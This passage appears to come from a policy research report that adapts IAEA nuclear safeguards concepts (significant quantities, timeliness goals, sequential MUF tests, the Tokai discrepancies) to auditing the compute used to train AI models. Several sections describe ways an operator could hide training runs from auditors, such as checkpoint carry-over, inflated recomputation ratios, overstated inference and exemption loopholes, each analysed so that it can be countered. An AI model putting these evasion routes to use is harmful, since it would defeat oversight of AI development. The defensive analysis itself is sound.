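Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in the 1990s that the IAEA's values were too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, but they estimated that a skilled designer could get a one-kiloton explosion from about 1 kg. They wanted the IAEA to cut its values for direct-use material to roughly an eighth.

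The IAEA has kept these figures. Its allowance for losses explains part of the gap, since a 6 kg plutonium core plus 2 kg lost in processing comes to 8 kg. The 8 kg figure therefore suits a state building its first weapon to a design like that of 1945. It fits poorly with the agency's own estimates of conversion time, which assume that the state has already built its conversion plants, tested its processes, and made and tested every non-nuclear part of the weapon. A state that well prepared might also have a design that needs less plutonium.

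There is a practical case for leaving the values alone. Almost no bulk plant could meet a goal of 1 kg, so the goal would give inspectors little help in deciding where to spend their time. The pellet area's detectable loss is 4.9 kg, and the 8-tonne reprocessing plant's detectable loss of 260 kg would count as 260 SQs instead of 33. But this argument is about what inspectors can manage, and it does not answer Cochran and Paine's claim about how little plutonium a bomb needs.

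### Legal thresholds as candidates

By analogy, a significant quantity of compute would be the approximate number of operations at which nobody can rule out a developer training a dangerous model. Two round numbers in AI laws are candidates for this quantity.

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51(2), regulators presume that a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds this has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its developer then has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, 2025).

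California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also has a threshold of 10^26.

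Neither number has the kind of basis that 8 kg has. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law is meant to prevent catastrophes such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people, or to a billion dollars of damage, but no formula converts 50 casualties into 10^26 operations. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) think that EU legislators probably chose 10^25 to cover the most advanced models at the time of drafting.

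Baker and colleagues' definition of large-scale use leads to a similar range, since about 3,300 H100s working for 90 days reach 10^25 FLOP.

A developer can also accumulate hidden compute over time by saving a checkpoint and resuming training later. The data centre in Section 3 had 2 million unexplained chip-hours in one quarter, enough for about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so four such quarters would allow a single run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The IAEA calls the nuclear version protracted diversion, in which an operator takes small amounts that add up to an SQ within one balance period. A compute auditor would have to add up the unexplained amounts over several periods.

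### A quantity that shrinks

Better algorithms make any fixed threshold outdated. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues, working with the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance in predicting text had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate covers only text prediction, and gains from the later stages of training could make the true rate faster. Erben and colleagues add that testing efficiency at the scale of the largest models is prohibitively expensive and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly.

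For a capability that costs 10^26 FLOP today, these rates give:

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

If the plutonium needed for a weapon also fell by a factor of 3 each year, the SQ would drop from 8 kg to 2.7 kg after one year and 0.9 kg after two, slightly below the figure that Cochran and Paine proposed. Weapon designers did learn to use less material, but physics limits how little a design can use. Nobody knows of a comparable limit for algorithms.

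Detecting a smaller amount of hidden compute requires a more accurate measurement. By the 3.3σ rule, an auditor of the data centre with 100,000 H100s needs a σ of about 10 per cent to detect a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP. Two years later, detecting a run that produces the same capability would require a σ of 1.1 per cent if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, or 0.27 per cent if it falls by a factor of 6. If the data centre had also grown 16-fold by then, as in Section 4, the auditor would need a σ of 0.07 or 0.02 per cent. The best estimator in the 2026 experiment had a σ of about 15 per cent. Chip-hour counts are precise enough for all of these cases but miss mislabelled work.

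Erben and colleagues advise the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26, although these calculations would seem to call for lower legal thresholds. Their purpose is different. They want the threshold to pick out the ten to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, and the compute behind leading models grows four- to five-fold a year. They also doubt that regulators could keep up if the threshold stayed at 10^25, because they projected that between 25 and 2,007 models would be above it between August 2025 and August 2026. A capability that was dangerous at first may also become less so once people have defences against it.

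The parties to an agreement would have to choose between these purposes before setting a threshold. A rule for monitoring the leading developers needs a threshold that rises with the largest training runs, perhaps a tenth of the largest known run, an option Erben and colleagues discuss. They warn that developers could not plan around such a threshold and that leading laboratories might time their disclosures to move it. A rule meant to stop anyone from secretly building a particular capability needs a threshold that falls. The SQ is of this second kind, since it is meant to represent the same danger every year. An auditor looking for hidden work also needs this kind of threshold.

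Reviewing the threshold regularly helps only if regulators allow for progress between reviews. Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP now and the next review is in six months. By then it will take about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 a year, or 4.1 × 10^25 if it falls by a factor of 6, so the lower figure is the safer one to adopt at the start.

### What goes into the total

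The number also depends on which operations people count. This choice mattered less when pre-training took almost all the compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta used about 1 per cent as much compute to fine-tune its largest Llama 3 model on example answers as to pre-train it. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, the stages after pre-training took about 20 per cent of the compute.

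Some of that work generates training data without changing the weights, and it can account for most of the compute. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP of search to choose each move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on it. A rule that counted only weight updates would have missed more than 99 per cent of the computation.

The Commission's guidelines therefore start from the broad principle that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. But it may leave out the compute used to train a parent model used in distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing model's outputs. It may also leave out compute for research that helped only by teaching its staff something,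 and for synthetic data that anyone can access.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose a stricter rule. They want developers to count everything they spend on a project, including discarded branches and teacher models, because developers could move compute into whatever is exempt. For example, DeepSeek reported development costs of less than $6 million for DeepSeek-V3. They say this figure left out the training of a stronger model from which DeepSeek-V3 learned much.

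Suppose that a developer trains a teacher model, uses it to write private training data for a new model, and abandons some training runs along the way. The three sets of rules would give different totals for the new model:

| Stage | FLOP | European Commission | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5 × 10^25 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^25 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
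| Generating the private data | 2 × 10^25 | Counted | Counted | Left out |
| Training the teacher | 4 × 10^25 | Left out | Counted | Left out |
| Abandoned runs | 1 × 10^25 | Left out | Counted | Left out |
| Total | | 9 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^25 |

The same project exceeds a threshold of 10^26 under one set of rules but not under the other two. Erben and colleagues exclude the private data because other projects could reuse it, and because a company that buys such data should not have an advantage over one that makes its own. They treat distillation from a teacher's internal outputs as an open question.

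Casper and colleagues allow two exemptions. The first covers open models and data that developers got free from others, because the compute behind them is often impossible to trace. A developer could exploit this by publishing a half-finished model and then building on it as an open resource, so regulators might still count anything that the same developer released in the previous six months or so. The second covers work that only reduces risks to society, such as filtering child abuse material out of training data, because counting it would discourage developers from doing it. Developers would have to justify this exemption in an itemised report that others can audit. The Commission's exception for public synthetic data has the same loophole as the first exemption, since a developer could publish its data set and stop counting the compute behind it.

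They also propose a separate threshold for cost. Paying people to write training data can be expensive but uses no compute, while generating it with a model can take a lot of compute but cost little, so a developer who stays below one threshold may cross the other. Invoices would give an auditor another record to compare with the chip logs.

Even with agreed rules, the total is an estimate. The Commission accepts any method that a developer believes to be accurate within 30 per cent. Erben and colleagues compared two common methods on 23 estimates and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. One method uses chips and running time, and the other uses the rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token. They propose that developers report both results and take the geometric mean. Errors of this size hardly matter when a law sorts models by factors of ten, but they are serious in a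 balance, because 30 per cent of a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP is 2.7 × 10^25, more than the EU's threshold.

The FLOP count also depends on numerical precision. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, and an H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the chips ran 8-bit operations, the 2 million unexplained chip-hours in Section 3 would come to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^24.

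### Operations counted twice

The rules also differ on the calculations that chips repeat during training to save memory. The Commission leaves these repeats out. Casper and colleagues would count them, because the chips did the work. Baker and colleagues use both figures, calling the count without repeats "model operations" and the count with them "hardware operations". An auditor who measures hardware operations from outside could allow the operator a fixed number of them per declared model operation. If the agreed ratio is 1.5 and the operator's software needs only 1.2, the operator could declare a run of 10^26 model operations and hide 3 × 10^25 hardware operations. A ratio of 1 would prevent this, but operators would have to give up a technique that makes training considerably more efficient. Inference normally has no repeats, so the problem arises mainly in training.

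Operators can also declare work that their chips never did. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this, and a response to each:

- An operator could claim to have run a job more often than it did. The auditor would look for near-identical declarations and permit only a few.
- It could submit code with useless calculations that the chips skipped. The auditor would have to inspect the code, and Baker and colleagues consider this the most difficult case.
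- It could declare inference whose answers it had predicted more cheaply. The auditor would ask it to reproduce the intermediate results as well as the answers.

These tricks all make the declared work look larger, but a developer trying to stay below a legal threshold needs it to look smaller. An auditor can use this conflict by relying on the same declaration both to account for chip-time and to check the threshold. Understating a training run would then leave some chip-time unexplained, while overstating it to cover hidden work might push the run over the threshold. An operator can avoid the conflict by overstating its inference, which the thresholds don't cover, so the auditor would have to examine inference claims especially closely.

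The legal total is also too narrow for the balance, which has to include the teacher model, the abandoned runs and the safety tests because they all used chip-time. An auditor would therefore need the kind of itemised report that Casper and colleagues recommend, with the legal total as one item.

### Compute as a first filter

Critics object that training compute is a poor guide to danger. Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that thresholds based on it were short-sighted and likely to fail. Erben and colleagues support thresholds but supply much of the evidence for this objection. In one study they cite, researchers raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45 to 68 per cent with about 2 per cent of its original training compute. Compute predicts average performance over many tests fairly well but predicts performance on a single task badly, and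 a regulator worried about bioweapons cares about a few specific tasks. Some models also improve by using more compute on each answer, which training totals don't count. The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

The usual reply is that a threshold only decides which models to examine first. Before training starts, when there is no model to test, a developer already knows roughly how much compute it will use, and outsiders can check the figure without seeing the code. Later steps can correct mistakes in both directions. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that a developer above 10^25 can contest the presumption of systemic risk, and that the Commission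 can designate a model below the line as a systemic risk. The California Legislature did not treat its line as final either. Its *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require further legislation.

This is a good defence of the current thresholds, because they sort models that developers have declared. It doesn't apply well to unexplained compute. An auditor who finds 10^25 FLOP missing from the account has no model to test and no developer asking to be exempted, so the decision has to depend much more on the amount. Baker and colleagues also note that proving a run stayed below a compute threshold does not show that the threshold was the right one.

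A hidden run could also start from another developer's published model, so the developer would have to supply compute only for the later stages of training. Similarly, a state that already holds highly enriched uranium needs less uranium-235 than one that starts from low enriched uranium. The Commission's guidelines are lenient here. A company that modifies another developer's model generally takes on that developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek-R1's later stages took about 20 per cent of the total, or a quarter of what came before, so a company that used the same proportion to modify a published model would fall below the threshold.

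These figures allow a rough estimate of a compute SQ. Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP to develop from scratch and reviews happen every six months. Progress at a factor of 3 to 6 a year would reduce the compute needed to between 4 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP by the next review. If a suitable published model exists and the later stages take a fifth of the total, a hidden run needs only about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The estimate is sensitive to the one-fifth share, which comes from a single model, and it would be far too high if developers learned to do the later stages with much less compute.

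## Choosing how quickly a diversion must be detected

A yearly balance may not reveal that 8 kg of plutonium is missing until eleven months after someone took it, when it could already be part of a bomb. The IAEA therefore sets deadlines for detecting a diversion, as well as the quantity that must be detected. An auditor of AI compute would need deadlines too. For the largest data centres, these would be shorter than most nuclear ones, because 100,000 chips can reach a legal compute threshold in days.

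### Conversion times and timeliness goals

The deadlines start from conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a given material into metal weapon parts. The IAEA's 2001 glossary sets out both the conversion times and the goals for timely detection:

| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
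| The same materials as pure compounds, unirradiated mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low enriched, natural or depleted uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The times rise with the number of steps left before the material can be used in a weapon. A state that holds metal only has to cast and machine it, while one that holds plutonium oxide has to convert it to metal first. Irradiated fuel is so radioactive that workers have to dissolve it and separate the plutonium remotely, behind heavy shielding. Low enriched uranium has to be enriched further in centrifuges.

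The agency starts counting when the material leaves the plant, and assumes that the state has its conversion plants ready by then. This assumption has a large effect on the figures. According to Thomas Cochran's paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a study at Oak Ridge National Laboratory concluded that a small improvised reprocessing plant could be running four to six months after construction began and could deliver its first 10 kg of plutonium metal about a week later. A careful state would build the plant before diverting any fuel, so inspectors who watched only the fuel would miss most of the preparation.

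The agency's advisory group on safeguards proposed the goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. Larrimore, who worked at the agency and helped draft its inspection rules, writes in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that they lasted for 40 years with one change.

Cochran objects that the one-month goal is too long. He accepts the estimate that metal can be made into weapon parts in 7 to 10 days, since Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945. A state that took metal just after an inspection could therefore have finished parts about three weeks before the next one. Even an alarm on the tenth day would leave no time for diplomacy, because the agency's staff must first report to the Board of Governors, which then reports to the UN Security Council. A table from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) repeats the center's conclusion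 that timely detection is "not possible" for metal. Cochran adds that inspections happen less often than the goals require, because the agency is short of money and member states resist.

A defender of the goals would say that a state may hold back if it expects the world to find out within weeks, even if nobody could stop it in time. This argument holds only if the state would still fear exposure once it had a weapon. The goals are easier to defend for irradiated fuel and low enriched uranium, because converting them for use in a weapon takes long enough for other governments to act.

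### Planning state by state

For many years the IAEA applied the same rules everywhere. Its Safeguards Criteria, drafted between 1988 and 1995, set how often and how extensively inspectors checked each type of plant, on the assumption that any state might be able to convert diverted material. States with large nuclear industries complained of too many inspections.

The agency now draws up a separate plan for each state. As the IAEA (2014) told its Board, staff first identify technically plausible ways the state could acquire weapon material, without judging whether it intends to. They then set objectives for detecting each step and adjust how often and how thoroughly inspectors check. Six factors may influence the plan, including the state's nuclear industry, its own accounting system and its cooperation with the agency.

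The IAEA's 2022 glossary no longer lists the three timeliness goals among its safeguards concepts, though it still lists the conversion times. It defines detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on a route to a weapon. Planners set targets, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. For states without such a plan, the agency still relies mainly on the old criteria.

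The change can lengthen deadlines. In states where the agency had concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear activity, it extended the detection goal for used reactor fuel from three months to a year. Larrimore explains that the agency thought inspectors would probably notice preparations for secret reprocessing. If they did not, a state could have its weapon parts for nine months or more before a yearly check found the fuel missing.

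Deadlines for finding undeclared activities are harder to define, because inspectors do not know when a hidden plant started operating. Larrimore asks what basis the IAEA could use to decide how often to look. *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* expects targets to state how often analysts study a country and how often inspectors visit. Such targets measure effort, which does not convert directly into a number of days before discovery.

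### Interim checks and near real time accountancy

The timeliness goals concern abrupt diversion, in which an operator takes a significant quantity in a single action. The protracted diversion described in Section 5 needs different checks.

To detect abrupt diversion, inspectors carry out interim inventory verifications between the yearly inventories. In the store with 400 sealed cans of plutonium described in Section 5, they might count the cans, examine the seals, review the camera recordings and measure a sample. If the operator removed four cans on 3 February, inspectors could discover that they were missing at the start of March without closing a full balance.

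Counting items does little to detect an operator who takes a few grams from each batch in a plant where plutonium flows through pipes as a liquid. Such plants usually use near real time accountancy, the frequent balancing of a running plant mentioned in Section 4. The operator keeps a running record of every item and transfer, including the uncertainty of each measurement, and makes it available to the agency almost immediately. Where nobody can measure the material inside a piece of equipment, the operator has to estimate it by a documented method.

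Most of the material being processed in a reprocessing plant sits in tanks between the main stages, where staff can measure it. *Near Real Time Material Accountancy Technical Status Report (1983)* identified the solvent extraction system, which separates the plutonium chemically, as the difficult part because its contents seemed impossible to measure directly.

In a trial in May 1981, the operator of the Barnwell plant in South Carolina ran uranium solution through the equipment for a week and recorded the measurements. Beedgen (1988), in *Statistical Near-Real-Time Accountancy Procedures Applied to AGNS Minirun Data Using PROSA*, treated four separation columns as one accounting area and closed a balance every five hours. About 30 kg of uranium entered the area in each five-hour period. The standard deviation of each balance was about 8 kg, or 27 per cent of the throughput. Most of it came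 from the contents of the columns, which Beedgen assumed staff could measure only to within 20 per cent.

Uncertainty in the stock matters less when a balance covers a longer period. Over a month, the flows are large compared with the stock in the columns. Over five hours, the uncertainty of the flows shrinks, but the uncertainty of the stock stays the same. Closing the balance more often therefore makes each result less informative, so inspectors have to read the results together.

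### Two tests on a sequence of balances

In the cumulative MUF test, the inspector adds the results as they arrive:

CUMUFᵢ = MUF₁ + MUF₂ + … + MUFᵢ

The inspector raises an alarm if CUMUFᵢ exceeds a threshold sᵢ, which is a constant times the standard deviation of the sum. Beedgen chose the constant by computer simulation so that the chance of any false alarm in the whole sequence stayed at the intended level.

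The statistician E. S. Page devised a test that forgets old results when they look innocent:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + MUFRᵢ − k), with S₀ = 0

Here MUFRᵢ is a residual, the part of this period's MUF not predicted from earlier ones. Successive balances are related because overestimating one period's closing stock lowers that period's MUF and raises the next, and a faulty scale affects them all. The inspector subtracts an allowance k from each residual so that small positive errors do not accumulate, and raises an alarm when Sᵢ exceeds a limit h. Beedgen also ran a mirror-image sum to catch negative residuals.

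Take the reprocessing plant from Section 4 that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and closes a balance every month. Its σMUF for one month is 6.7 kg. Suppose that errors in different months are unrelated, so that each residual is simply that month's MUF, and that the operator takes 8 kg every month. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent over a whole year, an inspector who tests each month separately needs a threshold of about 17.6 kg. For the cumulative test the threshold is about 2.3 × 6.7 × √i kg. For Page's test, take k = 3.4 kg and h = 27 kg, which give a slightly lower chance of a false alarm:

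| Month | MUF (kg) | Cumulative MUF (kg) | Threshold for the sum (kg) | Page's S (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 15.4 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 12 | 21.8 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 14 | 26 | 26.7 | 15.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 29 | 30.8 | 15.4 |
| 5 | 12 | **41** | 34.5 | 24.0 |
| 6 | 10 | 51 | 37.7 | **30.6** |

No single month comes near 17.6 kg. The cumulative test raises an alarm in month 5 and Page's test in month 6.

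The cumulative test is not always faster. Suppose the operator was honest for six months, the six results happened to add up to −15 kg, and the thefts then produced the figures in the table. By month 12 the cumulative MUF would be 36 kg, below the threshold of 53 kg, so the test would raise no alarm all year. Page's sum never falls below zero, so it would still exceed 27 kg by month 12.

In the original series, the operator has taken 40 kg of plutonium, or five significant quantities, by the time of the first alarm. The first 8 kg was taken four months earlier, and an operator who took it as oxide would need only one to three weeks to convert it. The tests can detect a smaller total loss than a yearly balance could, but they miss the goal of detecting the first significant quantity within one month. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* states that no procedure is both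 the most sensitive and the fastest, so designers have to compare tests on particular patterns of loss.

Correlated measurement errors make detection harder. A scale that reads 1 per cent too high produces a steady run of positive MUFs, and so does a steady theft. After a few months both patterns become predictable and are subtracted when the residuals for Page's test are calculated, so a theft at a constant rate from the first day is somewhat harder to detect.

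In Beedgen's data, four tests on 19 balances from the Barnwell trial gave one alarm, in the eighth period, from a test closely related to Page's. That alarm disappeared when Beedgen averaged the hourly readings and corrected measurement errors in one column. A sensitive test will detect a faulty instrument as readily as a theft, which helps the plant's operators but leaves an inspector with more alarms to explain.

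### How fast a cluster reaches a threshold

The data centre with 100,000 H100 chips can perform about 3.46 × 10^24 FLOP a day at 40 per cent of peak speed. The time a hidden run needs is

days = threshold / (share of the cluster × 3.46 × 10^24)

For the thresholds in European law and in California and New York, that gives:

| Share of the cluster doing hidden work | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
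| 100% | 3 days | 29 days |
| 25% | 12 days | 116 days |
| 5% | 58 days | 580 days |
| 1% | 290 days | 8 years |

The top row corresponds to abrupt diversion and the bottom rows to protracted diversion. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours however the operator spreads the work, or 3.2 per cent of the data centre's chip-hours over 90 days. That is more than three times the 2 million unexplained chip-hours in Section 3, so a quarterly balance would show it if the operator left the time unexplained. But if the operator used the whole cluster for the first three days of the quarter, the auditor would learn of it 87 days after the run finished.

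The balance period plus the time the auditor needs must therefore be shorter than the time in the table. If the auditor needs two days to collect and compare the records, a full-cluster run of 10^26 FLOP requires a balance at least every 27 days, and a run of 10^25 FLOP requires one almost every day. If the operator never diverts more than 5 per cent, quarterly balances would detect a run of 10^26 FLOP in time, but not one of 10^25.

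An auditor can close chip-time balances daily far more easily than a nuclear operator can close material balances. Nobody has to empty any equipment, the number of chips is exact, and the auditor can split a running job at midnight. The material inside the Barnwell columns made balances over short periods inaccurate, but chip-time has no equivalent source of error. Daily balances would still miss mislabelled work.

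Sequential tests would help less with estimates of the FLOP actually performed. The best estimator in the 2026 experiment had a σ of about 10 per cent for a data centre with three kinds of job. If 5 per cent of the work is hidden, one quarterly test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate has about a 13 per cent chance of detecting it. If the errors in different quarters were unrelated, adding up six quarters would raise that chance to about 34 per cent. But if the operator runs the same kinds of job every quarter, the estimator is wrong in the same direction each time, and the chance stays at about 13 per cent however long the auditor waits.

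Planning by state also has a counterpart for compute, because the time to a threshold depends on the number of chips. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs 290 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, so quarterly balances could be enough, while a cluster of 100,000 needs daily ones. The auditor would have to count all the chips a company controls together, since ten small clusters can take turns training the same model.

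### The counterpart of conversion time

Plutonium leaves a plant in an instant and is converted afterwards. Diverting compute takes as long as the training run, and most of the conversion is complete when the run ends. The remaining steps are post-training (the later stages, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, that turn a raw model into a useful one), testing, and deployment (installing the model on the chips that will run it).

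There is no agreed table of times for these stages, but a rough one is possible. Assume that a model takes 10^26 FLOP in all and that post-training accounts for a fifth of that, as it did for DeepSeek-R1. The time left then depends on what the operator already has:

| What the operator holds | FLOP still needed | Whole cluster | 5% of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, data and code only | 10^26 | 29 days | 580 days |
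| A checkpoint halfway through pre-training | 6 × 10^25 | 17 days | 350 days |
| A fully pre-trained model | 2 × 10^25 | 6 days | 116 days |
| Finished weights | None | Time to copy a file | Time to copy a file |

The rows run in the opposite order to the IAEA's table, from raw ingredients to finished weights, the closest equivalent to weapon metal. A trillion-weight model occupies 2 terabytes, which take about half an hour to copy at one gigabyte per second. No audit interval could be short enough to catch such a copy in time, so an agreement would have to rely on guarding finished weights.

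These times are minimums because some parts of post-training, such as waiting for people to write or judge examples, do not speed up with more chips. The last stages could also happen at a site the auditor had never visited. For a run of this size, fine-tuning on the scale of Llama 3's, about 1 per cent of pre-training, would take at most 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could do in a month. The IAEA gave used fuel a longer deadline because it expected to notice preparations for secret reprocessing. An AI auditor would have less reason to expect to notice preparations.

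It would be prudent to set the detection deadline as though the operator will skip testing and deployment, and to treat any delay they cause as extra time. The IAEA likewise does not count the time a state needs to transport diverted material or assemble the weapon. A company that plans to sell a model will usually test it for some time and must provide enough chips to serve its customers, but an operator with a hidden model might skip most of the tests and run it on a few servers for its own purposes.

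### Lost chip-hours and saved weights

A state can lawfully accumulate plutonium under safeguards for years and then seize all of it in one day. Compute auditing has one advantage over the nuclear case, because an operator cannot save up unused computing capacity to shorten the 29 days in the table. An auditor who has counted the chips knows the most that the operator could have computed in any period.

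An operator can carry saved checkpoints from one balance period to the next, and even to another site, so it could stop a hidden run just before an announced inspection and lose almost no progress.

If an operator diverts 5 per cent of the cluster towards a run of 10^26 FLOP and the auditor notices at the end of the first quarter, the operator has already completed about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the checkpoint still exists, the whole cluster could finish the run in 24 days, compared with 29 days from scratch, and the auditor should shorten the balance period to match. The auditor could return to the old deadline only after accounting for every copy of the checkpoint, because deleting one copy doesn't show that the others are gone.

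Delay does not always hurt the operator either. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 a year, an operator with 5 per cent of the cluster could wait six months, start with the newer methods and finish in about 517 days, including the wait. That is two months sooner than if it had started at once and kept to the old methods.

Inspectors who find stolen plutonium in time can put it back under seal, but an auditor who discovers a hidden run cannot recover the chip-hours or the knowledge the operator's staff gained. The deadline for detection should therefore be the first use of the model. For the 5 per cent diversion above, an alarm after one quarter would come about 490 days before the run finished. For a three-day run on the whole cluster, a quarterly balance could come weeks after the operator started using the model.

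Besides shortening the balance period, an agreement could restrict deployment to give the auditor more time. Developers would promise not to use a new model until the auditor had closed the balance for the months in which they trained it. For declared models, a slow audit would then delay the release rather than lead to a violation being discovered after the model was in use. An operator with a hidden model would ignore the promise, but would have to run the model on chips whose hours also appear in the accounts. The auditor would therefore have another chance to find it among the hours labelled as inference.

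## What happened when nuclear balances did not close

A deadline for detecting a diversion is useful only if somebody acts on the alarm. When nuclear balances have failed to close, plant staff and inspectors have usually looked for a mistake first. In the best-known cases, in Japan, Britain and France, they took between a month and most of a decade to attribute the discrepancy to trapped material, bad measurements or a leak. Iran is a different problem because inspectors have been unable to check its most sensitive uranium since June 2025.

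### From a discrepancy to the Security Council

Bytchkov and Carlson, in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, quote the IAEA's definition of an anomaly, which covers any unusual condition that might result from diversion and any problem that keeps the agency from reaching a conclusion about a state. A locked door can therefore be an anomaly, as can a drum that weighs too little. The agency assumes that a state that breaks its agreement will produce anomalies that inspectors can find. If they find none, it may conclude that the state complied. When they do find anomalies, its conclusion is only as reliable as the explanations they accept.

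The usual steps, partly set out in INFCIRC/153, are:

1. Inspectors search the records for clerical errors and compare them with those of whoever sent or received the material.
2. The operator explains the difference, and staff measure doubtful items again or clean out the equipment.
3. The state sends the agency a special report if an unusual incident may have caused a loss, or if walls or seals have changed unexpectedly.
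4. If the explanations are inadequate, the agency can ask for a special inspection, which may cover places that routine inspectors do not visit. The state has to agree.
5. If the Board of Governors finds that the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion, it may report the state to the UN Security Council.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has rarely reported a state to the UN Security Council, though it can do so without proof that anyone diverted material. In February 1993 it asked for a special inspection of two sites in North Korea because its sample analysis contradicted the state's account of its plutonium. North Korea refused, and the IAEA's Board of Governors reported it to the Security Council in April.

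### Plutonium in the glove boxes at Tokai

In October 1988 PNC, a Japanese state corporation, began operating a plant at Tokai that made reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium oxide powder. Technicians handled the powder in 17 glove boxes, which are sealed chambers with gloves built into the walls. Some powder, called residual holdup, stuck to the equipment and collected in corners and cracks. The designers had expected a holdup of about 1.5 kg of plutonium per box, or about 25 kg in all. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy* reported that the holdup was about 20 kg in 1990, still within the expected amount. By May 1994 three of the boxes held about 43 kg.

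Lyman puts the plant's total MUF in 1994 at about 69 kg. PNC had worked with Los Alamos on an instrument that measured the plutonium without opening the boxes, but its uncertainty was about 15 per cent, or about 10 kg, so the readings could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the boxes open, remove the powder and analyse it chemically. PNC refused, and the dispute stayed private until 9 May 1994, when the Nuclear Control Institute published a letter asking the American government to press for the plant's closure.

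Three days later a South Korean radio station reported that Japan had never declared the plutonium, and the IAEA reproduced the claim in a circular. The agency's inspectors, though, had known about the buildup since soon after the plant opened. Yukiya Amano, then a foreign ministry official and later head of the IAEA, insisted that Japan had hidden nothing from the agency. Even Jinzaburo Takagi, a leading Japanese critic of nuclear power, doubted that any plutonium had left the plant, but he worried that other countries might think it had.

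PNC then spent $100 million to shut the plant, recover the powder and install new glove boxes. In November 1996, eight years after the plant opened and two and a half years after the letter, it announced that MUF had fallen below 10 kg. A remainder just under 10 kg would still be more than one significant quantity.

### The shortfall at Tokai's reprocessing plant

Tokai also had an older and larger discrepancy at its reprocessing plant, which had been running since 1977. Reactor operators estimated how much plutonium the fuel contained when they shipped it, and the plant measured what it received. By January 2003, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the plant had extracted 6,890 kg, 206 kg less than the estimates. The gap was just under 3 per cent of the total, or about 25 significant quantities.

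A few months later the Japanese government accounted for most of it. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) gives the breakdown:

| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Went into highly radioactive liquid waste | 106 kg |
| Decayed in storage | 29 kg |
| Probably stuck in the metal tubes that had held the fuel | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

The largest entry depends on measurements that were poor for most of the plant's life. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* (2003), the IAEA had inspected the plant since 1977 but agreed with Japan only in 1996 to sample the waste tanks at random. In 1998 it gave the Japanese authorities the results, which differed from the operator's declarations. The operator then improved its methods during a shutdown that lasted until 2000. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's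 director general, said he remained confident that nobody had diverted any material.

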